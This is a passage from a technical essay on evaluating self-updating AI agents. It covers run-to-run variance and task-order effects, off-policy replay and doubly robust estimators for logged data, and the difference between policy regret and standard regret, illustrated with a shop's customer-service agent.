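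Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation across three runs with and without memory for two methods in 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because chance alone would raise the standard deviation in about half the cases, and both methods share the same no-memory runs, so an unusually consistent baseline affects two cases. One such baseline had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which produced increases of 600% and 429%. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, in one numbered and one shuffled order, the standard deviation rose in 8 of 12 cases for GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also rose in 10 of 16 cases on a set of office tasks with a third method, which lets an agent edit its own memory files. Memory probably makes runs less consistent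 in some settings, but the study doesn't establish that this is true in general.

Its clearer result is that a single run isn't enough. ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in the numbered order had a p-value of 0.23, which means that chance would produce a gap at least that large in 23% of such comparisons if memory made no difference. Three more runs per condition brought the gain to 1.4 points and the p-value to 0.07. ReasoningBank's gap between best and worst runs on the shopping tasks also grew, from 3.2 points with three runs to 8.0 with six. Some of that growth is automatic, because more runs give more chances of an extreme score. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and it rose from 1.3 to 2.5. (The published standard deviations divide by the number of runs instead of one fewer, so with three runs they are about 18% too low.)

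### Separating order from chance

Because identical runs differ, two orders will give different scores even if order has no effect. To separate the two sources of variation, the evaluator needs several seeds per order. If each order is run with n seeds, the average scores of the orders vary for both reasons:

variance of order means = between-order variance + seed variance / n

Suppose the shop replays the experience in four different orders, with three seeds for each. The frozen copy scores 57 on the probes, and scores from runs in the same order have a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points.

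| Order | Mean score of three runs | Gap to frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | +4 |
| 2 | 64 | +7 |
| 3 | 55 | −2 |
| 4 | 60 | +3 |

The four means average 60, so the mean gain is 3 points. Their distances from 60 are 1, 4, −5 and 0, and the squares of these sum to 42. Dividing by 3 (one fewer than the number of orders) gives a variance of 14. Chance accounts for 9 / 3 = 3 of that, which leaves a between-order variance of 11, or a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Order matters slightly more than chance here, and in one of the four orders the agent finished worse than its frozen copy.

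The shop will get one ordering and one run next month, so both sources of variation apply in full. The variance of the gain is 11 + 9 = 20, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 points around an expected gain of 3. If scores follow a bell curve and these estimates are right, there is about a 25% chance that updating will make the agent worse than the frozen copy. An evaluator who had tested only the second ordering would have reported a gain of 7 points, and repeating that ordering a hundred times would only have made that figure look more certain.

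The estimate of 11 is rough because it comes from only four orders. The calculation can also give a negative number, which the evaluator should treat as zero. If the shop only wants to know the average gain, it should spend its 12 runs on 12 different orders. The variance of the overall average is then 20 / 12, or about 1.7, compared with 14 / 4 = 3.5 with four orders. The shop should run several seeds per order only if it also wants to know how much order matters. On WebArena, a run without memory costs about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so 12 runs would cost around $300 plus a little for the memory.

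The same reasoning helps interpret the WebArena results. The two shuffled orders are less than one point apart in every row of that table, while on WebArena the numbered order is 4 to 7 points above both. With only two shuffles, this is tentative evidence that random orders score about the same and that the numbered order is unusual. Scores varied more between shuffles on smaller groups of tasks. On the 48 tasks that involve several sites, AWM scored 22.2% in one shuffle and 32.6% in the other.

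### Two studies where order made little difference

In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained a separate model, the curator, to add, edit or delete an agent's skills after each task. Neither the curator's weights nor the agent's changed during the test. They ran the same 120 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, in six different orders, starting each run with an empty skill library. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-8B, solved between 54.2% and 57.5% of the tasks in each order.

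The experiment ran each order only once, so its results can't separate the effect of order from chance. The six scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which includes both, so the effect of order alone is probably not much larger than that. The skills made a much bigger difference. In the main ALFWorld experiment, on 134 tasks, the same agent scored 39.6% without memory and 55.0% with EASE.

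*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one reordering of the tasks on each of three benchmarks. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, keeps a running estimate of each skill's reliability and revises the skills accordingly. On 40 financial tasks it solved 28 in the original order and 27 in the new one. On the other two benchmarks, which cover written procedures and database commands, it solved all 20 tasks in both orders.

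This result is much less informative. Without any skill updates, the agent had already solved 19 of 20 tasks on each of the two easier benchmarks, so learning could add only one task in any order. On the financial tasks, it had solved 25 without updates, and the gain was three tasks in the original order and two in the new one. With one run per order, that difference could easily be chance, and chance could also have hidden a larger order effect.

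These studies seem to disagree with Ye and colleagues, perhaps mainly because they compared different things. The six ALFWorld scores come from shuffled orders, and the WebArena results agree with them when shuffled orders are compared with one another. Neither study tested an order known to run from easy to hard against a random one. Random orders don't always give similar scores, though. A-Mem's customer-service scores in AgentStream varied widely across three random orders, and chance may explain only part of that.

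The learning methods differ too. Xiong and Tan's curator can delete or rewrite a bad skill, so an early mistake need not last. AWM and ReasoningBank, as Ye and colleagues describe them, only add to their memory. The curator had also trained on short streams of ALFWorld tasks in random order, the kind of sequence it later faced. An agent that starts at about 40% on clearly specified household tasks also has more to gain from ordinary lessons than one that starts at 55% on ambiguous web tasks. Ye and colleagues had chosen a stronger starting agent than earlier studies of the same methods, and small gains can turn into losses more easily.

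### Update rules that ignore order

Some update rules give the same result for the same evidence in any order, but an agent that uses one can still depend on order. Wu and colleagues point this out about their own method. In its simplest form, the estimate of a skill's reliability depends only on counts:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Three successes and three failures give an estimate of 4 / 8 = 50% in any order. But the agent acts on the estimate along the way, retiring a skill once it has at least three failures and an estimate below 45%. If the three failures come first, the estimate after the third is 1 / 5 = 20%, and the agent retires the skill before the next task. If the three successes come first, the estimate never falls below 50%, so the agent keeps the skill and at most adds a fix for a failure that has recurred. After that, the two runs use different skills, so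 later tasks can turn out differently and the counts of successes and failures may no longer match.

Replaying stored transcripts would miss this, because the outcomes in a transcript are fixed. If the estimates matched in every order, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter. It does matter once the agent acts on what it has learned.

A similar question arises for agents that update their weights. The usual approach is to continue training from the latest weights, so each update builds on the one before:

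θₖ = Train(θₖ₋₁, newest experience)

Recent tasks then tend to have more influence than old ones, and the agent may forget. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, instead return to the original weights at every update and train on all the successful attempts stored so far:

θₖ = Train(θ₀, all stored successes)

Their agent does this after every ten successes. It also prompts a second copy of the model for advice when it is unsure of its next action, and stores the advice it followed as part of the successful attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 78.3% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 24.6% for the same model without advice or updates.

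Restarting from the original weights should make the final agent less sensitive to task order, because training treats early and late successes the same way. Order still matters somewhat, since the agent stores only its successes, and which tasks it solves depends on what it has already learned. Order affects the stream score more. If the agent solves 70% of its early tasks, it reaches ten successes and its first update after about 14 tasks. If the early tasks are harder and it solves 35%, the first update comes after about 29, so the agent attempts about 15 more tasks without any benefit from training.

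## Scoring a learner on a log that another agent produced

An evaluator can let an agent attempt benchmark tasks again, but a shop can't rerun last month's customer complaints. It has only a log of what followed the old agent's actions. If the old agent offered a voucher and the updating agent would have offered a refund, nobody knows how the customer would have responded to the refund.

Websites that recommend news or show advertisements have the same problem. They record whether a visitor clicked on the article they displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Researchers solved the problem for a restricted setting called a contextual bandit. In each round, the system receives a context (what it knows about the visitor), picks one of K actions, and gets a reward for that action only. Contexts come from outside the system, so its choice doesn't affect who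 visits next. The solution depends on the logging policy, the rule by which the agent that produced the log chose its actions.

### Why the logging policy should be random

Suppose half of the shop's customers are calm and half are angry, and the agent can offer either a refund or a voucher. The table shows how often each offer resolves the ticket.

| Offer | Calm customers | Angry customers | All customers |
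|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Voucher | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Last month the staff gave vouchers to calm customers and refunds to angry ones. Vouchers resolved 80% of tickets and refunds 50%. An evaluator relying on these figures would prefer an agent that always offers vouchers, although one that always offers refunds would have a resolution rate 20 percentage points higher. A longer log would have the same problem, and sorting the log by mood wouldn't help because no angry customer got a voucher.

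If the staff had tossed a coin for each ticket, both offers would have gone to the same mix of customers, and the log would show the correct 70% and 50%.

### Keeping only the events that match

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) turns this idea into a procedure for scoring a system that learns as it goes. The procedure needs a log whose actions were chosen uniformly at random from the K options.

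1. Start the learner from its checkpoint.
2. Show it the context of the next logged event, but not the action or the outcome.
3. Let it choose one of the K actions.
4. If it picks the logged action, reveal the outcome, add the reward to its score, and let it update.
5. If it picks another action, discard the event and leave the learner's state as it was. An agent with a memory must not keep even the customer's message.
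6. At the end of the log, divide the total reward by the number of events kept.

The frozen copy goes through the same log without the updates in step 4, and the gap is the difference between the two averages. Unlike the passive learner in a shared-stream comparison, the updating agent learns only from actions it chose.

The proof that this works goes one event at a time. Suppose the learner's history so far is one that it could have had in live use, with the right probability. It now sees a new context and picks an action. Whichever action it picks, the random logging policy had a 1 in K chance of having taken the same one:

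P(keep the event | context, history) = 1/K

Because this chance is the same for every context, discarding the mismatches does not change the mix of customers. The next event the learner keeps therefore has a typical context and a typical outcome for the chosen action. The history that includes this event is again as likely as it would be in live use, and the same argument applies to each later event. Li and colleagues prove that every possible history is exactly as likely under replay as in live use, provided the events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

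An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single replay of a learner can still be far off. Li and colleagues give the example of a learner that picks the good action forever if the first visitor has a certain feature, and the bad action forever otherwise. Its expected score is 50%, but each run scores either 0 or 100%, however long the log. Real learners are less extreme. In a test on 4 million visits, with 100 runs on random halves of the data, the scores of three common algorithms had standard deviations between 1.1% and 2.4% of their averages. The runs shared much of their data, so scores from separate logs would probably vary more.

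### The test on Yahoo's front page

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one article at a time from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November, the site showed randomly picked articles to one group of visitors, which gave Li and colleagues about 40 million logged events. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, revised every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed the second group's sequence of articles on the random log, and the resulting click rates were very close to the live ones on each day.

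Visitors in the second group often saw the same article several times and probably became less likely to click on it, which breaks the assumption of independent events. Li and colleagues first corrected for this by counting consecutive views of an article by one visitor as a single view.

The test of learners was less direct. Three models estimated click rates, the first for all visitors together, the second separately for each of 18 groups by age and gender, and the third from each visitor's individual features. Each model served live visitors and got at least 2 million views a day, and the researchers divided its replay score by its live score. They didn't expect a ratio of 1, because the site's business rules sometimes forced an article into the panel and the log didn't record when. But if replay is fair, the ratio on a given day should be the same for every model.

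The ratios of the first two models, plotted against each other over 16 days, followed a line with a slope of 1.019. For the simplest model and the personalised one, over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares models reliably. But if the second line passes close to the origin, replay shifted one model's score by about 11% relative to the other's, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

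All three live models also updated from the clicks of the randomly served group, not from those of their own visitors, so their choices didn't affect what they learned. The effect of an agent's choices on what it learns is the hardest part of judging an updating agent, and the proof is the only evidence that the scoring method handles it.

### What replay costs

Replay keeps about 100,000 events from a log of a million events with ten possible actions. From Yahoo's log of 40 million events with 20 articles, it keeps about 2 million, which is plenty, and researchers can use the same log to score any number of learners. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018) used *contextual*, a software package for such tests, to compare seven algorithms on 45.8 million logged events in under 24 hours.

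The shop has 2,000 tickets a month. With ten possible actions, replay keeps about 200 of them. At a resolution rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each copy's score and can reach 5 points for the gap between them. The 5-point gap the shop wants to detect could easily arise by chance.

A larger log would reduce this noise but not a second problem, which Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) call time acceleration in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*. The learner updates only on the events it keeps, so with ten actions it goes through a month of change but learns from only a tenth of the month's events. In the shop's month, it learns from about 50 of the first 500 tickets, which are refund disputes, before the holiday rush begins. News articles stay active for between a few hours and two days, so a learner on a news page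 may have little time to find out which ones are popular. Nicol and colleagues think this explains why a simple, fast-learning algorithm that ignored information about the visitor won a competition that used replay on Yahoo's data.

The frozen copy doesn't learn, so time acceleration doesn't affect its score. If the updating agent improves steadily with practice, the gap measured by replay will therefore be too small.

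When a task has several steps, matching whole runs takes too many logged runs to be practical. If the logging agent chooses uniformly at random among ten options at each of ten steps, about one logged run in ten billion matches the learner's choices. Weighting the matches instead of counting them doesn't help. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) shows that with uniformly random logging and K options per step, each matching run of T steps gets a weight of Kᵀ, so the estimate depends on a few very large weights. Replay avoids this in a bandit problem because the rounds are independent and each one can match separately.

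### When the log favours some actions

Few companies would let an agent choose uniformly at random. Suppose the shop's log comes from an agent that offered refunds 80% of the time and vouchers 20%, regardless of the customer. The learner offers refunds to angry customers and vouchers to calm ones. By the table, its true resolution rate is 65%. Plain replay keeps 80% of the angry customers' tickets but 20% of the calm ones', so the resolution rate over the kept tickets is 56%.

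Rejection sampling fixes this by also discarding some of the matches. If the evaluator keeps every matching voucher ticket but only a quarter of the matching refund tickets, each kind of customer has a 20% chance of staying in, and the average returns to 65%. In general, the evaluator keeps an event with probability

c × π / p

where p is the probability with which the logging policy took the logged action, π is the probability that the learner would take it now, and c is a constant small enough that the result never exceeds 1. This requires a record of p for each event, and the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the learner might want.

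Rejection sampling can waste most of the log. If the logging policy took some action only 1% of the time and the learner always chooses it in certain cases, c can't exceed 0.01, so the evaluator discards about 99% of the events. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, reduce the waste by using the rejected events to estimate the score and by letting c be slightly too large.

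Using rejected events takes a reward model, which is a rough prediction r̂ of how well each action would do. Write r for the reward in the log. For every event, kept or not, the evaluator computes

estimate = r̂(learner's choice) + (π / p) × (r − r̂(logged action))

If the learner chooses at random, the first term is an average over its choices, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the reward model predicts that a voucher resolves 40% of tickets, the true figure is 50%, and the learner wants to offer a voucher. If the logged action is a refund, π is zero and the estimate is the model's 0.4. If it is a voucher that worked, the estimate is 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.4, and if it is a voucher that failed, the estimate is 0.4 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.6. Refunds make up 80% of the log, and the two voucher cases 10% each. The average is 0.32 + 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.5, which is correct although the model was wrong.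 This estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct if either the reward model or the recorded probabilities are right.

For an agent that changes, the evaluator combines both calculations. Rejection sampling decides which events enter the learner's history and trigger updates, and the doubly robust formula uses all the events to estimate how well the learner currently performs. In one experiment, a simulated learner sorted news stories from a set of 40,000 into four topics over 300 rounds. Dudík and colleagues report that their method improved the estimates by about an order of magnitude. The data included the correct topics, so they could calculate the true score, but the experiment did not involve a live service.

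The price of a larger c is bias, which can build up as a wrongly accepted event affects later updates. If ε measures how far the acceptance rule departs from the correct one in each round, the error in the total reward after T rounds is at most

T(T + 1)/2 × ε/(1 − ε)

With T = 300 and ε = 0.0001, the worst-case error is about 4.5 rewards, or 1.5 points on the average score. Many real errors will be smaller.

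Dudík and colleagues also note that if the agent under test is the one that produced the log, the method can keep every event. A randomised frozen copy is therefore a good choice to produce the shop's log, because the updating agent starts out identical to it and replay discards almost nothing at first. If the frozen copy offers refunds half the time and the updating agent has moved to 80%, the largest ratio π/p is 1.6, and the evaluator can keep 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the tickets. But if the updating agent has learned to call in a supervisor, which the frozen copy never does, the log contains no information about that choice.

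### Stretching a short log

Nicol and colleagues deal with time acceleration by enlarging the log. From T records they draw K × T with replacement, so each record appears about K times, and then run replay, which keeps about T. They repeat this many times and average the scores to estimate the learner's performance after a full month of practice, and they also measure how much it varies.

The learner might memorise the repeated records, so the method adds a little random noise to each context. This is easy when a context is a list of numbers, but there is no obvious equivalent for a customer's email, and an agent with a memory could recognise the tenth copy of a complaint even if it were reworded. The method also assumes that nothing changes during the period the log covers. To handle change, Nicol and colleagues cut the log into windows short enough to treat as static.

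The proof covers only agents whose behaviour has stopped changing. The evidence for learners comes from experiments on simulated data and on about 630 portions of Yahoo's log, where the method was more accurate than plain replay. The "true" scores in the Yahoo experiment were averages of replays on larger samples.

### Tasks with several steps

*Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) extended replay to tasks in which each action affects what comes next. Its evaluator builds new runs from single steps of old ones instead of matching whole runs. It sorts the log into queues, one for each combination of state and action. For example, one queue might hold every outcome recorded after the agent asked for a photo in a refund dispute with the order record open. When the learner takes that action in that state, the evaluator draws a random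 entry from the queue, gives the learner the result, and moves it to the state that followed. The evaluator uses each entry only once, and the simulation stops when the learner needs an entry from an empty queue.

Suppose the log has 100,000 tickets of ten steps each, the state is the step number, and the logging policy picked one of ten actions at random at each step. This gives 100 queues with about 10,000 entries each. A learner that always takes the same action at a given step can work through about 10,000 tickets before a queue runs out. Matching whole runs would almost certainly yield no tickets.

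The queues work without the logging policy's probabilities, even if that policy wasn't random, because the learner's own choice determines which queue to use. They require a known, limited set of states, and the next result must depend only on the current state and action. If angry customers get more photo requests and the state doesn't include the customer's mood, the queues will give wrong results.

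Mandel and colleagues prove that each step the learner receives has the same distribution as in live use, given its history. Averages over many simulations can still be biased, because the stopping point depends on the learner's behaviour. A learner that settles early on one action uses up that action's queue and stops sooner, so the simulations that reach the thousandth ticket aren't representative of all simulations.

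A per-state version keeps one queue for each state and applies rejection sampling to the entries, which makes better use of the data when the learner and the logging policy choose similar actions. A per-episode version accepts or rejects whole runs, so it needs no list of states, but it may need a lot of computation.

| Method | What the log must contain | What must hold in the world |
|---|---|---|
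| Plain replay | Actions picked uniformly at random | Independent contexts, a fixed list of actions |
| Rejection sampling | Random actions with known probabilities | The same |
| Doubly robust, for changing agents | The recorded probability of each logged action, and data for a reward model | The same |
| Bootstrap for short logs | As for plain replay | The same, and nothing changes within each window |
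| Queue for each state and action | Every state and action the learner will need, several times over | Known states that capture everything relevant |
| Queue for each state | The same, with known probabilities | The same |
| Per-episode rejection sampling | Whole runs with known probabilities | No list of states needed |

Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, note that when observations are rich, each one occurs only once, so the queues are empty almost immediately. They trained a neural network to group observations into a small number of underlying states, and built a queue for each group. They tested the method on a grid of 25 cells where the agent saw its exact coordinates, which never repeat. From a million logged steps, it simulated a median of 16 training rounds of 5,000 steps each, or about 80,000 steps.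 Using the true cells instead of the learned groups gave 17 rounds.

The learned groups gave a learning curve close to the real one, but some groups combined cells that are far apart, and simulated runs jumped from the starting corner to a distant region, which the real grid doesn't allow. A support conversation has far more states than a 25-cell grid, and grouping them correctly would be much harder.

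### Language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its own actions, so K has no fixed value. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how likely a base model was to produce each logged command from a terminal benchmark. The average negative log-likelihood was 10.25 for the base model's own actions and 12.20 for those of a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Even if 10.25 covers an entire action, it corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 28,000, and the paper describes the figure as per token, which would make a match rarer still. An evaluator who kept only exact matches would discard the whole log.

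The usual way around this is to group actions into a short menu. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a deployed health coach by reducing each turn to two choices, which tool it used and which style it wrote in. For the shop, the menu might be refund, replacement, voucher or supervisor. This assumes that the wording within each category makes no difference, so the method can measure improvement in the agent's decisions but not in its writing. If the updating agent offers the same refunds as the frozen copy but has learned to explain them better, it will be scored on the frozen copy's explanations, and the measured gap will be zero.

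The health coach's log did not record the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate them from features of the user and the conversation. The classifier's average calibration error was 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the choice of style. If it estimated 0.357 for an action whose true probability was 0.20, the action's weight would fall from 5 to 2.8. The log covered 23 sessions. The researchers treated each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

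An evaluator who has saved the frozen copy has a better way to estimate the probability of a logged action, at least when the agent chooses from a menu. That probability is hard to calculate directly because a model that reasons before acting can reach the same decision by many routes. Instead, the evaluator can restore the copy at a logged decision and run it 100 times. If it offers a refund in 20 runs, the probability of a refund is about 0.20, give or take 0.04. Rare actions need many more runs, since an action with a 1% probability won't appear at all in 37% of 100-run samples.

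The contexts also depend on earlier actions in ways that logging probabilities cannot correct for. A customer who gets a voucher this week may come back next week because of it, and within a ticket every reply depends on the one before. Replay is valid for the first decision on each ticket, as long as customers rarely return. For later steps, the evaluator needs states that capture the whole conversation, or a separate environment for each copy of the agent.

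Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, try to learn such an environment from the log. They treat the logging policy as unknown and reject weighting, because the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. They train a model to generate the next observation after each of the agent's actions, so that the agent can act in a simulation. They report that this method ranks agents correctly across several benchmarks and does better than older estimators. But errors can add up from step to step, and the model learns how the environment reacts only from the log, so its response to a new kind of action will be unreliable.

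Liu and colleagues estimate the value of fixed agents, as do the likelihood and health-coach studies where they estimate value at all. To judge an updating agent, the simulator would have to produce experience good enough to learn from, since the agent could otherwise pick up the simulator's errors and score well because of them. Liu and colleagues' method also fits a small adapter for each new agent, and an agent that updates its weights might need a new adapter after every update.

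### What to log now

The shop could get these estimates for one decision per ticket at modest cost. If it picks at random from the menu of four offers on all 2,000 tickets, replay keeps about 500 tickets for each copy, and the standard error of the gap is at most about 3.2 points. Ten months of tickets would reduce that to 1 point.

Full randomisation will be too risky for many decisions. The agent could instead follow its own preference 90% of the time and otherwise pick from the menu at random, which gives each of the other three offers a probability of 2.5%. Rejection sampling would then keep only about 50 tickets a month for a learner that always makes a definite choice. Randomising fully on a separate tenth of the tickets also leaves 50, so a shop using rejection sampling can choose whichever is easier to run. The doubly robust method gets more out of the first arrangement because it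 also uses the tickets that rejection sampling discards.

For each randomised decision, the log should hold:

- The menu as it stood, including any offer that a company rule removed or forced. Yahoo's unrecorded rules are the reason Li and colleagues had to compare ratios instead of scores.
- The probability of every option at the moment of choice. The doubly robust method needs only the chosen option's, but per-state rejection sampling needs all of them, and nobody can reconstruct them reliably if the agent has since changed.
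- Everything the agent had in front of it, along with its checkpoint, so that the evaluator can show the same context to another copy or rerun the old one.
- The full reply, so that the evaluator can check whether wording differs between the copies within one category.
- The outcome over the same period for every option, with missing ratings marked as missing. In the health coach's log, 80% of turns had a rating. If customers who get vouchers rate less often than those who get refunds, the averages will be wrong even though the offers were random.
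- An identifier for the customer, so that the evaluator can find repeat visits and measure how far the tickets are from independent.

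## Giving each copy its own environment

The evaluator has to let each copy make its own offers and deal with the consequences, because logs don't show how last month's customers would have responded to offers they never received.

The frozen copy needs its own history because an agent's work changes how its customers behave. For example, if the updating agent remembers earlier complaints, regular customers may get used to writing "same problem as last time". The frozen copy, whose memory stops on the first of the month, can't tell what happened last time. If it had been answering these customers all along, they would have kept explaining their problems in full. Scoring it on the updating agent's customers would therefore count failures that it wouldn't have had with its own.

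### Two ways to measure regret

Online learning is the study of algorithms that act, incur a loss, and adjust. Researchers judge such an algorithm by its regret, how much more it lost than some alternative would have. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that the usual definition of regret stops making sense when losses depend on earlier actions. They call whatever sets the losses the adversary, and it is adaptive if it takes the algorithm's past actions into account. An adversary need not be hostile, so a shop's customers count as an adaptive adversary.

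Let Xₜ be the action in round t, and fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) the loss in that round, which can depend on every action so far. The alternative is a fixed sequence of actions y₁, …, y_T, often the same action every time. The two measures are:

standard regret = max over y of E[ Σₜ ( fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, yₜ) ) ]

policy regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y₁, …, yₜ)

Standard regret compares the algorithm's loss with the loss an alternative action would have incurred in each round, given the algorithm's actual past actions. Policy regret instead assumes the alternative was played from the first round, so the adversary responds to that history. The two are equal if losses depend only on the current action.

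They can be far apart when an early action has lasting effects. Suppose that choosing A in round 1 costs 0.5 in that round and in every later one, whatever the algorithm does afterwards, while choosing B in round 1 costs nothing then or later. An algorithm that starts with A loses 50 over 100 rounds. Compare it with always playing B:

- Standard regret is 0.5 for the first round. In round 2, the formula uses the cost of B after a first round of A, which is 0.5, exactly what the algorithm paid. The same holds for the other 98 rounds, so the total stays at 0.5.
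- Policy regret is 50 − 0 = 50, because an algorithm that had played B from the start would have lost nothing.

Arora and his co-authors point out that an algorithm can also have low standard regret by making every alternative look bad. If some action causes a loss of 1 in the next round whatever the algorithm plays, repeating it keeps standard regret low while the total loss grows. An updating agent could do something similar by accident. If it starts to keep customer notes in a shorthand that only its later versions can interpret, the frozen copy will do worse on the updating agent's stream, and the gap will grow without the updating agent resolving any more tickets.

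A frozen copy follows a fixed policy, so its score in its own environment serves as the alternative's score in policy regret. But the evaluator uses only this one alternative, whereas policy regret uses the best in a class.

### What a learner can guarantee

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an unrestricted adaptive adversary. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

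The proof uses two actions, A and B, where A is the one the algorithm picks first with a probability of at least one half. If the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every later round whenever the first action was A, the algorithm's expected loss over 100 rounds is at least 49.5, whereas always playing B gives a loss of zero. Standard regret is zero, because no choice after the first round changes the loss.

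This is a worst case, and most customers are more forgiving. The proof's adversary never forgets the first action. If its losses depend only on the current action and the m before it, there is a remedy. The algorithm groups the rounds into blocks of length τ, longer than m, plays one action throughout each block, and learns only from the block's average loss. If its standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret against any constant action is at most

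τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ

The first term is the loss from having fewer, longer blocks to learn from. The second covers the start of each block, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous action, and the third covers rounds left over at the end. With 10,000 rounds, a memory of one round, R(J) = √J and blocks of 22, the bound is about 469 + 455 + 22 = 946, compared with a maximum possible loss of 10,000.

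An evaluator can use longer runs to reduce the previous version's effect on the results. If customers' behaviour depends on how the agent treated them over the last 50 tickets, a run of 60 tickets mostly measures their reaction to the previous version, while a run of 2,000 mostly measures their reaction to the current one.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret doesn't imply low standard regret. In some settings, any sequence of actions that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. In a version of the paper's example, the algorithm earns 0.6 for playing the same action as in the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two equal actions, and nothing if the previous two actions differed. The table gives totals over 100 rounds, ignoring the first two.

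| Behaviour | Earned | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A, A, B, B, and so on | 50 | −10 | 10 |

Never switching earns the most. But in every round, standard regret credits the alternative with the 1 point for a switch and ignores the zero that would follow, so the best behaviour looks the worst. (The outline of the proof in the paper pays 0.5 for a repeat. At exactly 0.5, the second behaviour earns as much as the first and has no regret on either measure. A slightly higher payment removes that exception.)

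The conflict arises only with an unusual adversary. The same paper shows that when both sides are self-interested learners that react only slightly to each other's last few actions, low standard regret also brings low policy regret. So if customers adjust slowly, scoring the frozen copy on the updating agent's history may be roughly right.

Work from 2026 widens the range of adversaries against which learning is possible:

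- Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, covers games in which the learner sees only part of the situation. The opponent remembers a limited number of the learner's recent policies (complete rules for acting) and responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, scored against the response that this policy would have produced.
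- *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything but limits the total size of its reactions.
- *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) lets the alternative itself change over time, as long as players behave similarly after similar histories. This would suit a comparison of two update methods, where neither agent is frozen.

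All of these results concern a learner that experiences only one history, but an evaluator can go back and try another. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2014) describes an ideal form of feedback, called counterfactual feedback, in which the learner finds out after each round what it would have lost under every possible sequence of past actions. Ten tickets with four possible offers each already give more than a million sequences, which is too many to try. An evaluator only needs to run two of them, the updating agent's and the frozen copy's.

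### Four runs instead of two

Running each copy in its own environment shows the total effect of updating, but not how much of it comes from the agent's skill and how much from the tickets it attracts. To help separate the two, the evaluator does two more runs after each copy has worked through its own stream, giving each copy the tickets that the other received. Only the arriving tickets are reused, because the customer still has to respond to whichever copy is answering.

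Suppose the shop gets these resolution rates:

| | Frozen copy's stream | Updating agent's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 50 | 44 |
| Updating agent | 58 | 62 |

The own-stream gap is 62 − 50 = 12 points. It measures what the shop gains from switching on updating, including the effect of customers' responses to it, and corresponds to policy regret.

On the frozen copy's stream, the gap is 58 − 50 = 8 points, which is how much updating helps with tickets from customers who are used to an agent that doesn't change. It's also a fair forecast for an updating agent that handles too few tickets to influence customers' habits.

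On the updating agent's stream, the gap is 62 − 44 = 18 points, the counterpart of standard regret. This gap overstates the benefit of updating, but it shows how far the resolution rate would fall at first if the shop went back to the frozen copy tomorrow. The rate would drop from 62% to about 44%, because customers would still behave as the updating agent had taught them to. It would then rise towards 50% if customers returned to their old habits.

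The table also shows that the frozen copy scores 6 points lower on the updating agent's stream than on its own, and that the updating agent scores 4 points higher on its own stream than on the frozen copy's. The own-stream gap of 12 points is therefore 18 − 6 or 8 + 4, depending on which copy the evaluator moves to the other's stream.

The own-stream gap can have the opposite sign to the other two. In the earlier example, where customers bring more refund disputes to an agent that handles them better, the own-stream gap was −3.5 points, while the gap on the frozen copy's even mix was +7.5. The frozen copy would resolve only 38% of tickets on the updating agent's refund-heavy stream, making that gap +8.5.

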